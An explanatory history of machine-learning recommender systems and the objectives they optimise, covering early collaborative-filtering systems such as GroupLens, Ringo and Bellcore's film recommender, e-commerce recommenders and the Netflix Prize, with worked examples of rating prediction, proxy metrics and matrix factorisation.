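# The History of Machine-Learning Recommender Systems and Their Objective Functions

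## What it means for a recommender to optimise something

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items from a catalogue for a particular person. The items may be films, songs, news stories, hotels or other people's posts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually has no typed query, and has to work from what this person and others did before. Castells and Jannach's primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) lists Netflix, Spotify and YouTube among the many services where recommendations are central to the user experience.

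A recommender's objective is the number its builders set it up to raise or lower. Somebody has to decide what makes one item a better choice than another, and software can act on that decision only when it is expressed as a number. In the 1990s the objective was mostly the error in predicting people's ratings; YouTube later built its ranking around watch time. A working service has more than one objective, and people who argue about what "the algorithm" optimises are often talking about different ones.

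### Users, items and a mostly empty table

Nearly every recommender starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds what the service has recorded about that user and item, such as a rating, a play or a purchase. Almost all the cells are empty. If a film service carries 10,000 titles and a customer has rated 100 of them, 99% of that customer's row is blank.

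Castells and Jannach formally define the task using a function *f(u, i)*, the utility of item *i* to user *u*. The recommender shows user *u* the item with the highest value of *f*, or the top *N* items if it needs a list. The definition does not specify what utility is. In GroupLens, a 1994 news recommender, *f* was the user's rating of an item, predicted from the ratings of users with similar tastes. It could also be the probability of a click, or include the provider's profit.

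Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from the recorded tastes of others. Matrix factorisation, a common form, describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers. To make a prediction, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Because the method relies on recorded tastes, it needs no information about an item's content, but it has little data to work from when a user or an item is new.

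The records are of two kinds. Explicit feedback consists of judgements that users state, such as star ratings and thumbs. Implicit feedback is behaviour that builders read as a sign of preference, such as clicks, plays, skips and time spent. A service can collect implicit feedback without asking users for it, but it is harder to interpret. A purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item. In most datasets of this kind, as Castells and Jannach point out, a cell holds either a 1 or nothing, so a film that somebody would hate looks the same as a film they have never heard of.

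Engagement is a general term for measured use of a service, such as clicks, time spent, likes, comments, shares and return visits. In *Embedded Ethics*, a lecture for machine-learning students at the University of Toronto, Grosse and Coyne (2021) call it a business term, not a technical one, because each company defines it differently. Their example from Gmail is the percentage of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week.

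### How builders make a recommender and test it

Running a large service's best model over the whole catalogue every time somebody opens the app would take too much computation, so builders usually split the work into two stages. Candidate generation uses less computation to cut the catalogue down to a short list, and ranking then scores and sorts that list with a more complex model. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes such a system, in which candidate generation reduces an enormous collection to hundreds of videos. A video removed at that stage is never shown, however highly the ranking model would have scored it. Many services then reorder the ranked list to apply business rules or add variety.

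Before releasing a new version, builders test it offline by hiding part of the recorded data, training the model on the rest and measuring how well it recovers the hidden part. *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026) reports that Airbnb's search engineers trained models on a year of bookings, about 530 million examples, and tested them on the following seven days. Splitting by date matters because a model tested on randomly hidden cells can learn from other users' later records that a film was about to become popular, information it would not have when making real predictions.

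Researchers score a recommender differently depending on its task. If it predicts ratings, the traditional measure is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If it ranks items, they use measures that give more credit for relevant items near the top of the list.

In an offline test, no user sees the new recommendations. The hidden records come from people who were using the old system, so they do not record what those people would have clicked if the service had shown them something else. The final decision therefore normally rests on an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a service on different groups of users. The test typically runs for weeks, and users do not know which version they have. The service then adopts the version that does better on the chosen measure.

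Offline and live results disagree so often that Castells and Jannach treat the weak or missing correlation between them as a major open problem. Covington and Adams cite this disagreement as their reason for relying on live experiments at YouTube. *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories on a Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst live.

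### The four places where an objective enters

The training loss is the error that training reduces by adjusting a model's parameters. The ranking score is the number the service uses to sort candidate items before showing them. The launch metric is the measure used in an A/B test to decide whether to release a new version. The company goal is the firm's ultimate aim, such as making a profit or keeping subscribers.

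These can be four different quantities in one system. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) describes most of them. Airbnb's first neural network for ranking listings was trained to minimise squared error, with a target of 1 for listings the guest booked and 0 for the rest. Sorting by the network's output puts the likelier bookings first. Offline, the engineers tracked NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when the booked listing is nearer the top. Online, they measured bookings. NDCG is an offline stand-in for this launch metric, so it is not really a fifth quantity. Airbnb presumably wants bookings because they bring income and guests who come back. The network used the same inputs and the same loss as the decision-tree model before it, and in the live comparison it made no difference to bookings.

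Grosse and Coyne compare this layering to fitting a logistic regression by minimising cross-entropy and then tuning its settings for accuracy. They place engagement at the launch level. As far as Grosse knows, no learning algorithm optimises it directly, and companies use it to judge changes to the system. That seems right for a broad measure like weekly visits, which reflects a person's whole experience rather than any single item. But a model can be trained to predict components of engagement, such as clicks on one story, and the same lecture names Google News as an early example.

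An improvement at one level may not produce an improvement at the next. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) reviews about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com and reports that better model performance did not necessarily bring a business gain. Sometimes there was no more value to extract, sometimes the old and new models agreed so often that few customers saw any difference, and sometimes a model got better at winning clicks that did not turn into bookings. A more accurate model can also reduce bookings if it is slower to run, since conversion fell by about 0.5% when the company deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%. Even when two levels improve together, a large gain at one may accompany only a small gain at the other. In the 2026 Airbnb work, precision in identifying the places where guests book rose by 11.01%, while the number of guests who booked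 without cancelling rose by 0.17%.

Disagreement between the launch metric and the company goal is harder to notice, because the A/B test looks like a success. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which is not a recommender in the sense used here but is tested in the same way. A bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue rose too, probably because people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and advertisements looked better next to bad results. A team that decided launches by those two metrics would have shipped the bug and probably lost users later. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on such experiments by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, reports that Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, among them sessions per user, which should fall if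 people stop coming back.

### Three videos and one free slot

The ranking score alone can determine which item a recommender shows, as an invented example illustrates. A video site has one free slot on a user's screen and three candidate videos. For each video, the site's models predict the chance of a click, the minutes watched per click and the user's rating out of five. Multiplying the first two gives the expected watch time each time the site shows the video.

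| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes per click | Expected minutes per showing | Predicted rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The site gives the slot to A if it ranks by clicks, B if it ranks by expected watch time, and C if it ranks by predicted rating. The user, the videos and the predictions are the same in each case, and the predictions may all be perfectly accurate.

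Suppose the site runs an A/B test of click ranking against watch-time ranking, with 1,000 showings in each group. The click group produces 200 clicks and 200 minutes of viewing, while the watch-time group produces 100 clicks and 600 minutes. Watch-time ranking has therefore halved clicks and tripled viewing time. The experiment is sound, but the site cannot use it to decide which version is better until someone chooses clicks or minutes as the launch metric.

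Ranking by rating does worse still in such a contest. It would yield 50 clicks and 500 minutes, so it loses to watch-time ranking on both counts, even though the people who do watch C like it best. Whether the company should care depends on its goal. If well-liked videos are what keeps subscribers paying, C may be the right choice, but no number in the table bears on that. (B's lead over C is also thin. If viewers stayed with C for 13 minutes instead of 10, its expected watch time would be 0.65 minutes and it would win on that score as well.)

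### Proxies and what happens to them

Clicks, time spent and star ratings are proxies, measurable quantities that builders use in place of the one that matters. A proxy can fail even when the model predicts it perfectly. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives the example of recommending new Star Wars sequels to a Star Wars fan. The prediction error is close to zero, but the recommendation has little value because the fan almost certainly knows the films already. Other proxies work at first but do harm later. Misleading headlines raise click rates but make readers less willing to trust the next recommendation. A music service that plays only familiar artists will avoid skips, but its listeners may find nothing new and eventually leave.

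Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. On the invented video site, clicks might track interest fairly well until the ranking rewards them, which gives uploaders a reason to write titles that attract clicks whatever the video contains.

In a feedback loop, a system's recommendations shape the behaviour it learns from, which in turn shapes its later recommendations. As Grosse and Coyne stress, a service gets reactions only to the items it shows. While A holds the slot, the site therefore gathers plenty of data about A and none about B or C. Builders can break the loop by sometimes showing items they are unsure about, though this makes some recommendations worse in the meantime.

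Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Feedback loops produce it, and models that favour popular items score well in offline tests because the items with the most training records usually have the most hidden records too. This may be part of what happened at swissinfo.ch. Popularity still has some value as a signal, since things are often popular because people like them. Castells and Jannach cite work suggesting that, under certain conditions, a test with this bias still ranks competing systems correctly.

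### What counts as unintended, and how anyone would know

In this history, an unintended effect is one that the builders did not aim at, whether or not they foresaw it. This includes side effects that a company knew about and tolerated. It excludes effects that users may dislike but that somebody wanted. Jannach mentions that a hotel-booking site might recommend slightly more expensive hotels to raise its commission; if it does, the higher bills are intended. Unintended effects can also fall on people who never use the service. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) lists society as a possible "side stakeholder" alongside consumers, suppliers and the platform, but no launch metric in the examples above would measure harm to society.

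The builders' papers are the best record of what recommenders optimised, but the builders chose what to publish and had little reason to look for harm. Evidence on unintended effects comes mostly from other sources. Theory and simulation can show that an objective would produce an effect, given assumptions about people that may be false. Randomised experiments can establish that a ranking caused a change, but they tend to be short, and they miss slow effects and effects that reach everyone at once, such as creators changing what they make. Audits record what a service shows to automated accounts, which may not behave much like people. Logs of real use mix the recommender's influence with users' own choices. Internal documents and court records show what companies measured and worried about, but leakers or lawyers selected them for their own purposes. In surveys, users say directly whether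 they value what they get, though the results depend on the wording, on memory and on who responds.

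## Design papers of the 1990s: predicting ratings of news, films and music

*Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. It was meant for people swamped by e-mail, newswire stories and articles from Usenet, a worldwide network of public discussion boards called newsgroups. Keyword searches let too much through, so Tapestry let readers attach annotations to a document, such as a vote or an endorsement, and let other people's filters search for those annotations. Tapestry relied on its users to specify whose taste to trust and did not predict anyone's taste itself.

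Tapestry let users find documents through other people's replies. Suppose you want the interesting articles from a newsgroup for Unix experts but have no time to read it, and you know that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read everything there and reply to the better articles. You could ask Tapestry for all documents to which any of the three had replied. This was already a use of what Goldberg and colleagues call implicit feedback, since Smith does not have to rate anything. A document could become interesting hours after it arrived, when Smith replied to it, so Tapestry had to keep running every filter over its stored documents instead of checking each one once on arrival.

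A Tapestry filter had no objective in the sense used in this history. A document either matched the query or did not, although users could write their own rules to rank some matches above others. The drawback was that users had to already know people with good judgement. That was reasonable inside one laboratory, but much less so on Usenet, where more than 140,000 people posted articles in one fortnight of January 1994.

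### GroupLens and the weighting of strangers

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a system built at MIT and the University of Minnesota to help Usenet readers find the few articles worth their time among more than 8,000 newsgroups. Readers rated each article they read from 1 to 5, under a pseudonym if they liked. Servers collected the ratings, automatically chose whose to rely on for each reader, and sent back predicted scores for articles the reader had not yet opened. The reader's news program determined how these scores were used. One program ranked discussions by their highest predicted score, while another left the order alone and showed the scores in an extra column as advice.

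The method assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. It first measures how far two readers, say Ken and Lee, have agreed, using the Pearson correlation:

r(K, L) = Σ (Kᵢ − K̄)(Lᵢ − L̄) / √[ Σ (Kᵢ − K̄)² × Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)² ]

Here Kᵢ is Ken's rating of article *i*, K̄ is his average, and all the sums and averages cover only the articles that both have rated. The result runs from −1 (they disagree systematically) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (they move together). To predict Ken's rating of a new article, the server starts from his average and adds a weighted average of how far everybody else's rating of that article departs from their own average:

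prediction = K̄ + Σ r(K, J) × (J's rating − J̄) / Σ |r(K, J)|

where J stands for each person who has rated the new article.

Resnick and colleagues illustrate this with four readers. Ken's ratings correlate at +1 with Meg's and at 0 with Nan's, and he tends to disagree with Lee. The ratings below are invented but follow the same pattern.

| Article | Ken | Lee | Meg | Nan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
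| 1 | 5 | 1 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | – | 4 |
| 5 (new) | ? | 2 | 4 | ? |

Everyone's average rating for articles 1 to 4 is 3. Ken's ratings differ from that average by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and Lee's by −2, 1, −1 and 2. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the products gives −6, which is divided by 10 to give a correlation of −0.6. Ken and Meg have a correlation of +1. Lee rated article 5 one point below average and Meg rated it one point above, so Ken's predicted rating is 3 + (0.6 + 1) / 1.6, which is 4. Lee's low rating raises the prediction because Ken and Lee usually disagree.

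Nan's predicted score is lower, at about 3.1. She correlates at +0.8 with Lee and +1 with Meg, so their opinions nearly cancel. In the original example, Lee's low rating also pulled her prediction down, to 3.75.

Subtracting each reader's average lets the formula handle people who use the scale differently. If one reader only gives scores from 3 to 5, and another with identical tastes only gives 1 to 3, a 5 from the first becomes a predicted 3 for the second. The formula also works for a reader who thinks that 1 is the top mark, because the correlation turns negative. Resnick and colleagues therefore told users to "assign the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted for this article."

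The formula does not account for the number of articles used to calculate a correlation. Ken and Meg have rated only two articles in common, so their correlation can only be +1 or −1 (or undefined, if either of them gave both articles the same rating). Meg therefore gets the largest possible weight on the basis of two articles, more than Lee gets on four.

An earlier study also gave some reason to doubt the basic assumption, having found very small correlations between five people reading newswire articles. Resnick and colleagues replied that a larger group might contain better-matched pairs. They added that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so their servers kept a separate table of ratings for each newsgroup. Their own evidence at that point came from two pilots of earlier versions, with seven people at one site and four at the other. The four reported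 that the predictions were not much use at first but came to match their interests fairly closely.

A later, larger trial collected 47,569 ratings from 250 users over seven weeks. Slides by Konstan (2001), a member of the Minnesota group, compare personalised predictions with each article's average rating. In a humour newsgroup, the personalised predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.62, against 0.49 for the average. The figures were 0.55 and 0.41 for a Linux group, and 0.33 and 0.05 for a recipe group. Personalisation improved predictions in all three groups, but it helped most for recipes, where the average had almost no predictive value.

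### Ringo

Ringo recommended music, mostly by e-mail but also through a version on the Web. Shardanand and Maes (1995) report in *Social Information Filtering* that the MIT Media Lab opened it to the public on July 1, 1994, with announcements in only four newsgroups. Ringo had 1,000 users in less than a month and 2,100 by September. A newcomer sent a message containing the word "join" and received a list of 125 artists to rate. Some were among the most often rated artists, so that newcomers would have something in common with existing users. The rest were chosen at random, so that obscure artists kept collecting ratings. A server processed incoming mail once an hour.

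Ringo's ratings ran from 1 ("Pass the earplugs") through 4 ("Doesn't turn me on, doesn't bother me") to 7, for favourites the user could not live without. Users were told to skip artists they did not know and to rate the rest only by how much they liked to *listen* to them, disregarding musical skill, originality and everything else. The wording of the questionnaire was therefore a choice of objective. A user who admired Schoenberg but never listened to him was supposed to give him a low rating, and Ringo would then not recommend him or similar composers.

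Users could ask for artists they would enjoy, artists they would hate, or a prediction about one artist. Each recommendation came with a measure of confidence and any reviews that people of similar taste had written. Users could also add artists, which expanded the database from 575 to over 3,000 by September.

Shardanand and Maes compared four ways of making the predictions. The simplest takes the mean squared difference between two users' ratings:

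d(x, y) = average of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² over the artists both have rated

It ignores everyone whose difference *d* from the user exceeds a threshold *L* and averages the other people's ratings, with weights inversely proportional to *d*.

They also tried the Pearson correlation, as in GroupLens, and after inspecting the coefficients it gave they devised a variant, the constrained Pearson correlation. It replaces each user's average with 4, the neutral point of the scale:

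c(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − 4)(yᵢ − 4) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − 4)² × Σ (yᵢ − 4)² ]

The difference matters for users who mostly rate things they like. Suppose one person gives two artists a 5 and a 7, and another gives the same artists a 7 and a 5. Both people like both artists. The ordinary correlation is −1, which makes them perfect opposites, because each is above average where the other is below. The constrained version gives (1 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 0.6. Ringo then takes the users whose *c* exceeds a threshold and averages their ratings, weighting each by *c*:

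prediction = Σ c(x, y) × y's rating / Σ c(x, y)

The artist-artist method correlates artists instead of people. To predict how much a user called Murray will like Harry Connick Jr., it averages Murray's ratings of other artists, weighting each rating by that artist's correlation with Connick across all users. Shardanand and Maes again used the constrained correlation.

To compare the methods, they used the profiles of 1,000 users, covering 1,876 artists. They hid a random 20% of each person's ratings and predicted them from the other 80%. The main measure was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. As a baseline, they predicted each artist's average rating for every user. They calculated the error for all hidden ratings and separately for strong opinions (ratings of 1, 2, 6 or 7). The table gives one version of each method.

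| Method | Error, all ratings | Error, strong opinions | Hidden ratings it could predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artist's average | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Mean squared difference (*L* = 2.0) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Pearson, no threshold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Constrained Pearson (*L* = 0.6) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 91% |
| Artist-artist (*L* = 0.7) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 65% |

Across all ratings, personalisation reduced the error by only 0.2 or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a baseline that predicted each artist's average rating. Most of these averages were close to 4, so the baseline did well when users were indifferent to an artist. Where users had given a 6 or a 7, it was wrong by 2.1 points on average. People use a music service to find artists they will like, and Shardanand and Maes called the baseline useless for the cases users cared about. This is an early example of an average accuracy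 measure hiding most of what matters to users.

Shardanand and Maes chose the constrained Pearson method, although it did not have the lowest error. The artist-artist method was slightly more accurate on strong opinions but could not predict a third of the hidden ratings. Raising the similarity threshold, *L*, gives closer matches but fewer of them. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, only 41% of the hidden ratings could be predicted when *L* was raised to 0.75.

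Shardanand and Maes used the error to choose between methods and thresholds, not as a training loss. Unlike later matrix factorisation, none of the four methods has parameters that a computer adjusts to reduce the error. The ranking score was the predicted rating.

The test could not measure how well Ringo did its main job, suggesting artists that users did not know, because every hidden rating was for an artist the user already knew. The evidence for that is the mail the operators received. In the first weeks, much of it was about how badly Ringo performed. As more people joined, more of it described the recommendations as "unnervingly accurate", though many newcomers were still disappointed until they had rated their first batch of bad suggestions and tried again. I would not rely on this too much, since people who gave up on Ringo had little reason to keep writing.

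### Bellcore's films and the limit on prediction

Bellcore, a telephone research company in New Jersey, ran a film recommender by e-mail from October 1993. *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes the system. Each participant received an alphabetical list of 500 films, half of them a fixed set of popular titles and half a random selection, and rated the ones they had seen from 1 to 10. By the time of the analysis, 291 people had supplied about 55,000 ratings.

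For each new user, the system found the most similar viewers in a random sample of participants and fitted a regression that predicted the user's ratings from theirs. It then used the regression to predict ratings for every film the user had not seen, and sorted the films by predicted rating. This is closer to a trained model than anything in Ringo, because the system learned how to weight other viewers by fitting the user's own ratings instead of using a fixed formula. The system's reply also named the similar viewers, often with their e-mail addresses, and only four users chose to be anonymous.

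Hill and colleagues held back 10% of each person's ratings, and their predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.62. The ratings of two nationally known film critics correlated with viewers' ratings at only 0.22. This comparison favors the recommender, because a critic publishes one opinion for everybody and has no information about the individual reader. The average rating of all the other viewers would have been a fairer baseline, and Ringo and the Usenet trial used this kind of average.

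The more useful part of the paper concerns how good a recommender could possibly get. Hill and colleagues asked 100 early users to rate the same films again six weeks after their first ratings. Twenty-two did, but three were excluded because they had evidently copied their first ratings. For the remaining 19, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83, so people's own ratings were not perfectly consistent, which limits how accurately a recommender can predict them.

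If each rating is a true opinion plus random noise, the correlation of 0.83 between two ratings by the same person limits how accurate predictions can be. Both of those ratings contain noise, but a comparison between a rating and the true opinion includes noise only once. By standard statistical theory, the correlation in that comparison is the square root of 0.83, or 0.91. Even predictions that matched the true opinions exactly would not, on average, correlate better than that with people's ratings, so the system's correlation of 0.62 left a lot of room for improvement.

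I think the real limit on accuracy was probably lower. There were only nineteen volunteers, and some may have remembered their ratings from six weeks earlier, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Shardanand and Maes did not measure the noise in Ringo's ratings, but they expected it to be at least one point on the scale. If they were right, errors of 1.0 or 1.1 were already close to the best possible.

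### What the builders were worried about

The GroupLens paper discussed the system's social implications before it had more than a handful of users. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that a newsgroup gives its readers a shared history. If each reader saw only articles that similar people liked, the "global village" could fracture into "many small tribes", isolated from one another. They thought some splitting was inevitable and even desirable, since nobody can read everything, but saw it as an open question whether the groups would be closed or permeable. They argued that the groups might be permeable because many would form briefly and then disband, and because many people would belong to several at once and carry the best ideas between them. They had no data to support either argument. Researchers later tested for this kind of narrowing on MovieLens, the Minnesota group's film recommender.

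Resnick and colleagues also argued that errors in early ratings do not even out over time. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, others read it and mark it down. But if the first few rate it too low, the people who would have liked it may never open it, and the low score stands. The researchers suggested giving some people an incentive, such as money or fame, to read articles with low early ratings.

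Resnick and colleagues also recognised the weakness of offline tests described earlier, since readers who follow one method's scores may never rate the articles another method would have picked. For their next trial, they planned to have every participant read and rate every article in a training set, whatever the predictions. This is a sound remedy, but it takes a lot of effort from participants and seems impractical for a film catalogue.

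They also expected writers to respond to the system. If few people read bad articles, writers would have less incentive to post them, and Usenet would improve. They did not discuss the possibility that writers might learn to produce whatever got high ratings, regardless of its quality.

Shardanand and Maes were briefer. They ended their conclusions by saying they had not begun to explore the "very interesting and controversial social and economical implications" of systems like Ringo.

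### Reading time as a substitute for ratings

People have little reason to supply ratings. Resnick and colleagues noted that a selfish reader does best by waiting until others have rated an article. In their four-person pilot, the film newsgroup carried so much traffic that nobody was willing to read even a quarter of it, and the group soon dropped out of the test. Making the rating buttons easier to press has a limited effect. A measure that needs no effort would avoid the problem, and the obvious candidate was how long people spent reading.

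Researchers were already recording reading time. In 1992 Hill and other colleagues had built documents whose scroll bars were shaded to show where earlier readers had spent their time. GroupLens logged how many seconds a reader spent on each article before rating it, though its servers did not use the figure in 1994. According to Hill and colleagues, Morita and Shinoda followed eight users through 8,000 Usenet messages that same year and found strong positive correlations between the time people spent on a message and how interesting they said it was. Hill and colleagues concluded that reading time might be able to substitute for ratings. The GroupLens trial that Konstan and others reported in 1997 collected both ratings and reading activity from its 250 users.

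This is modest evidence, from only eight people, for an idea that later became central to video sites and feeds. Nobody had selected or written the messages to hold readers' attention, so the correlation describes reading time before anyone tried to increase it. Reading time is also ambiguous in single cases, since someone may spend a long time on a message because it is absorbing, long or badly written, or because they were interrupted.

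### Sales as the goal

By the end of the decade, online shops were using the same methods to sell books and records. Ringo grew into a company called Firefly, which Microsoft bought in 1998. Konstan and John Riedl of the GroupLens project co-founded Net Perceptions, which sold recommender software to online shops. With Ben Schafer, they surveyed six commercial sites as they stood in May 1999. *Recommender Systems in E-Commerce*, the resulting paper, describes recommenders as a way to increase sales by turning browsers into buyers, getting people to add products to an order, and keeping customers loyal. It gives no sales figures to show that recommenders had these effects, and Konstan and Riedl were in the recommender business.

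Amazon used several recommenders in its book section. One, Book Matcher, worked roughly like Ringo. Customers rated books on a five-point scale and got suggestions based on people with similar tastes. Another, "Customers who Bought", appeared on each book's page and listed other books that its buyers had frequently bought. Schafer and colleagues class this as item-to-item correlation. It resembles Ringo's artist-artist method but uses purchases instead of ratings. The list depends only on the book being viewed, so the shopper does not need to rate anything or have an account. A shop can also compute each book's list in advance instead of searching for similar customers at each visit.

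Counting joint purchases favors items that are popular with everyone. Suppose 1,000 people bought a book about bees, and of these, 200 also bought the year's bestseller and 100 also bought a beekeeping manual. A plain count ranks the bestseller first. But if 20% of all the shop's customers bought the bestseller, the bee readers were no more likely to buy it than the average customer. If only 0.1% of all customers bought the manual, the bee readers were 100 times as likely to buy it. The shop has to correct for overall popularity if it wants to recommend things related to bees. Whether to do so is a business decision, because recommending the bestseller may well produce more sales.

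CDNOW, a music shop, at first assumed that customers liked every album they owned, and let them correct this by marking an album "own it but dislike it". Schafer and colleagues proposed treating returned goods as negative ratings, and products that a customer saw in a list but did not click as mildly negative ones. A shop that relies on these signals learns mostly what people will buy, rather than how much they like listening to it.

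Schafer and colleagues wrote that the recommenders of 1999 mainly benefited buyers, but that a shop could use the same data to estimate how much each customer would pay. They called the ethical issues challenging, since the shop could earn ten cents on a product from one person and a dollar from another.

They also noticed a conflict between customers and shops over how much work a recommender should require. For customers, the best recommender may be one that needs no work and keeps no history, since it leaves them free to shop anywhere. A shop does better with one that customers have to teach, because they lose that work if they go to a competitor. Because shops installed the recommenders, Schafer and colleagues predicted that most would remember customers and ask them for some work.

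## The Netflix record: from rating error to subscriber retention

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its recommender, Cinematch, predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. On October 2 of that year the company published a large set of customers' ratings and offered one million dollars to the first team whose predictions had an RMSE 10% lower than Cinematch's. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) report in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* that there were more than 50,000 contestants. GroupLens and Ringo had also aimed to predict ratings accurately, but the Netflix contest measured the error to four decimal places.

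### The Netflix Prize

The published data contained 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, so 98.8% of the possible customer-film pairs had no rating. Almost half of the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings.

Netflix held back about 2.8 million more ratings, drawn from each customer's last few, and contestants had to predict them all. The company had secretly split these into a quiz half and a test half. A public leaderboard showed each team's RMSE on the quiz half, but only the test half counted for the prize, so a team could not win by resubmitting until its model fitted the leaderboard.

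| Predictions | RMSE, quiz half | RMSE, test half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | – |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Target for the prize | – | 0.8572 |
| Winning entry | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |

The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with an entry submitted on July 26, 2009, which lowered the RMSE from 0.9525 to 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement. A rival team, The Ensemble, submitted an entry with the same RMSE to four decimal places twenty minutes later. The rules compared scores only to that precision, so the earlier entry won the prize. Netflix had planned a second contest but cancelled it over legal concerns after two researchers argued that customers might be identifiable from their supposedly anonymous ratings.

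The winning RMSE is less than a tenth of a star below Cinematch's. Most of the improvement came in the first year. Amatriain reports in *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper about Netflix's own system, that the leading team was by then 8.43% ahead of Cinematch. The rest took almost two more years, perhaps because of the noise in people's ratings that Hill and colleagues had found at Bellcore. According to Amatriain, this noise limits accuracy to a level fairly close to the Prize's threshold.

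### How matrix factorisation predicts a rating

Feuerverger and colleagues call matrix factorisation arguably the most effective single method in the contest. An early contestant who used the name Simon Funk published a simple way to run it on a dataset as large as Netflix's.

The method starts with rating differences that don't depend on how well a person and a film match. Like GroupLens, it allows for generous and harsh raters, and it also adjusts for films that get higher or lower ratings than most. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) gives the example of a customer called Joe rating *Titanic*. The average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less than average. The baseline prediction is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

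Matrix factorisation adds a term for the match between the two:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the overall average, bᵤ is the customer's bias, bᵢ is the film's bias, and pᵤ and qᵢ are short lists of learned numbers that describe the customer and the film. Suppose Joe's list is (0.5, −1.0) and *Titanic*'s is (0.2, 0.6), though a real model has longer lists. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × 0.6, or −0.5, so the prediction falls from 3.9 to 3.4. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in advance. The second number might turn out to be high for romances and for people who enjoy them, in which case Joe's −1.0 would suggest that he doesn't.

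Training looks for the biases and lists that make this loss as small as possible:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵤ − bᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (Σ bᵤ² + Σ bᵢ² + Σ |pᵤ|² + Σ |qᵢ|²)

The first sum adds up the squared errors over all known ratings rᵤᵢ. If Joe actually gave *Titanic* 3 stars, the error is −0.4 and its square is 0.16. Without the match term, the error would have been −0.9 and its square 0.81. The rest of the formula, called regularisation, penalises large numbers in the biases and lists. With λ at 0.02, Joe's and *Titanic*'s biases and lists add 0.02 × (0.09 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 0.40), or about 0.04.

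The computer goes through the ratings repeatedly, adjusting every number slightly each time. If it subtracts the penalty from the error and changes Joe's bias by a hundredth of the result, the bias goes from −0.3 to −0.3 + 0.01 × (−0.4 + 0.02 × 0.3), or about −0.304. It adjusts the film's bias and both lists in the same way.

The penalty is there because many customers and films have few ratings, and a model with enough parameters can fit a few ratings perfectly without learning anything. Koren also used a simpler formula that shows the effect more clearly, dividing the sum of a film's deviations from the average by the number of its ratings plus 25. A film with a single five-star rating, 1.3 above the average, gets a bias of 1.3 / 26, or 0.05. A film with 1,000 ratings that average five stars would get 1,300 / 1,025, or 1.27.

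The training loss and the contest's measure are both based on squared error, apart from the penalty in the loss, so a team that lowered one could expect to lower the other. But some of the error doesn't affect which film to recommend. Joe's bias raises or lowers all his predictions by the same amount, so a model with only an average and biases would rank the films in the same order for every customer.

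Models of this kind scored surprisingly well. When Koren let the biases change over time, his RMSE on the quiz half was 0.9555, almost as good as Cinematch's. When he also let each film's bias depend on how many ratings the customer had entered that day, it fell to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's, even though the model still did not represent any customer's taste for particular films. Koren pointed out that such a model, however accurate, cannot personalise recommendations on its own.

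### What Netflix used and what it left out

Amatriain reports that the team that won the first progress prize, in 2007, spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms. Netflix got the source code and looked at the two algorithms that performed best. Matrix factorisation alone had an RMSE of 0.8914. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that uses a layer of hidden on-off units to predict a customer's other ratings from the known ones, had 0.8990. A weighted average of the two had an RMSE of 0.88, which by the quiz figures is about 7.5% better than Cinematch and most of the improvement achieved with all 107.

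The code for the two algorithms was built to handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the code could not adapt as customers added new ones. Netflix solved these problems and put both algorithms into service, and it was still using them in 2013.

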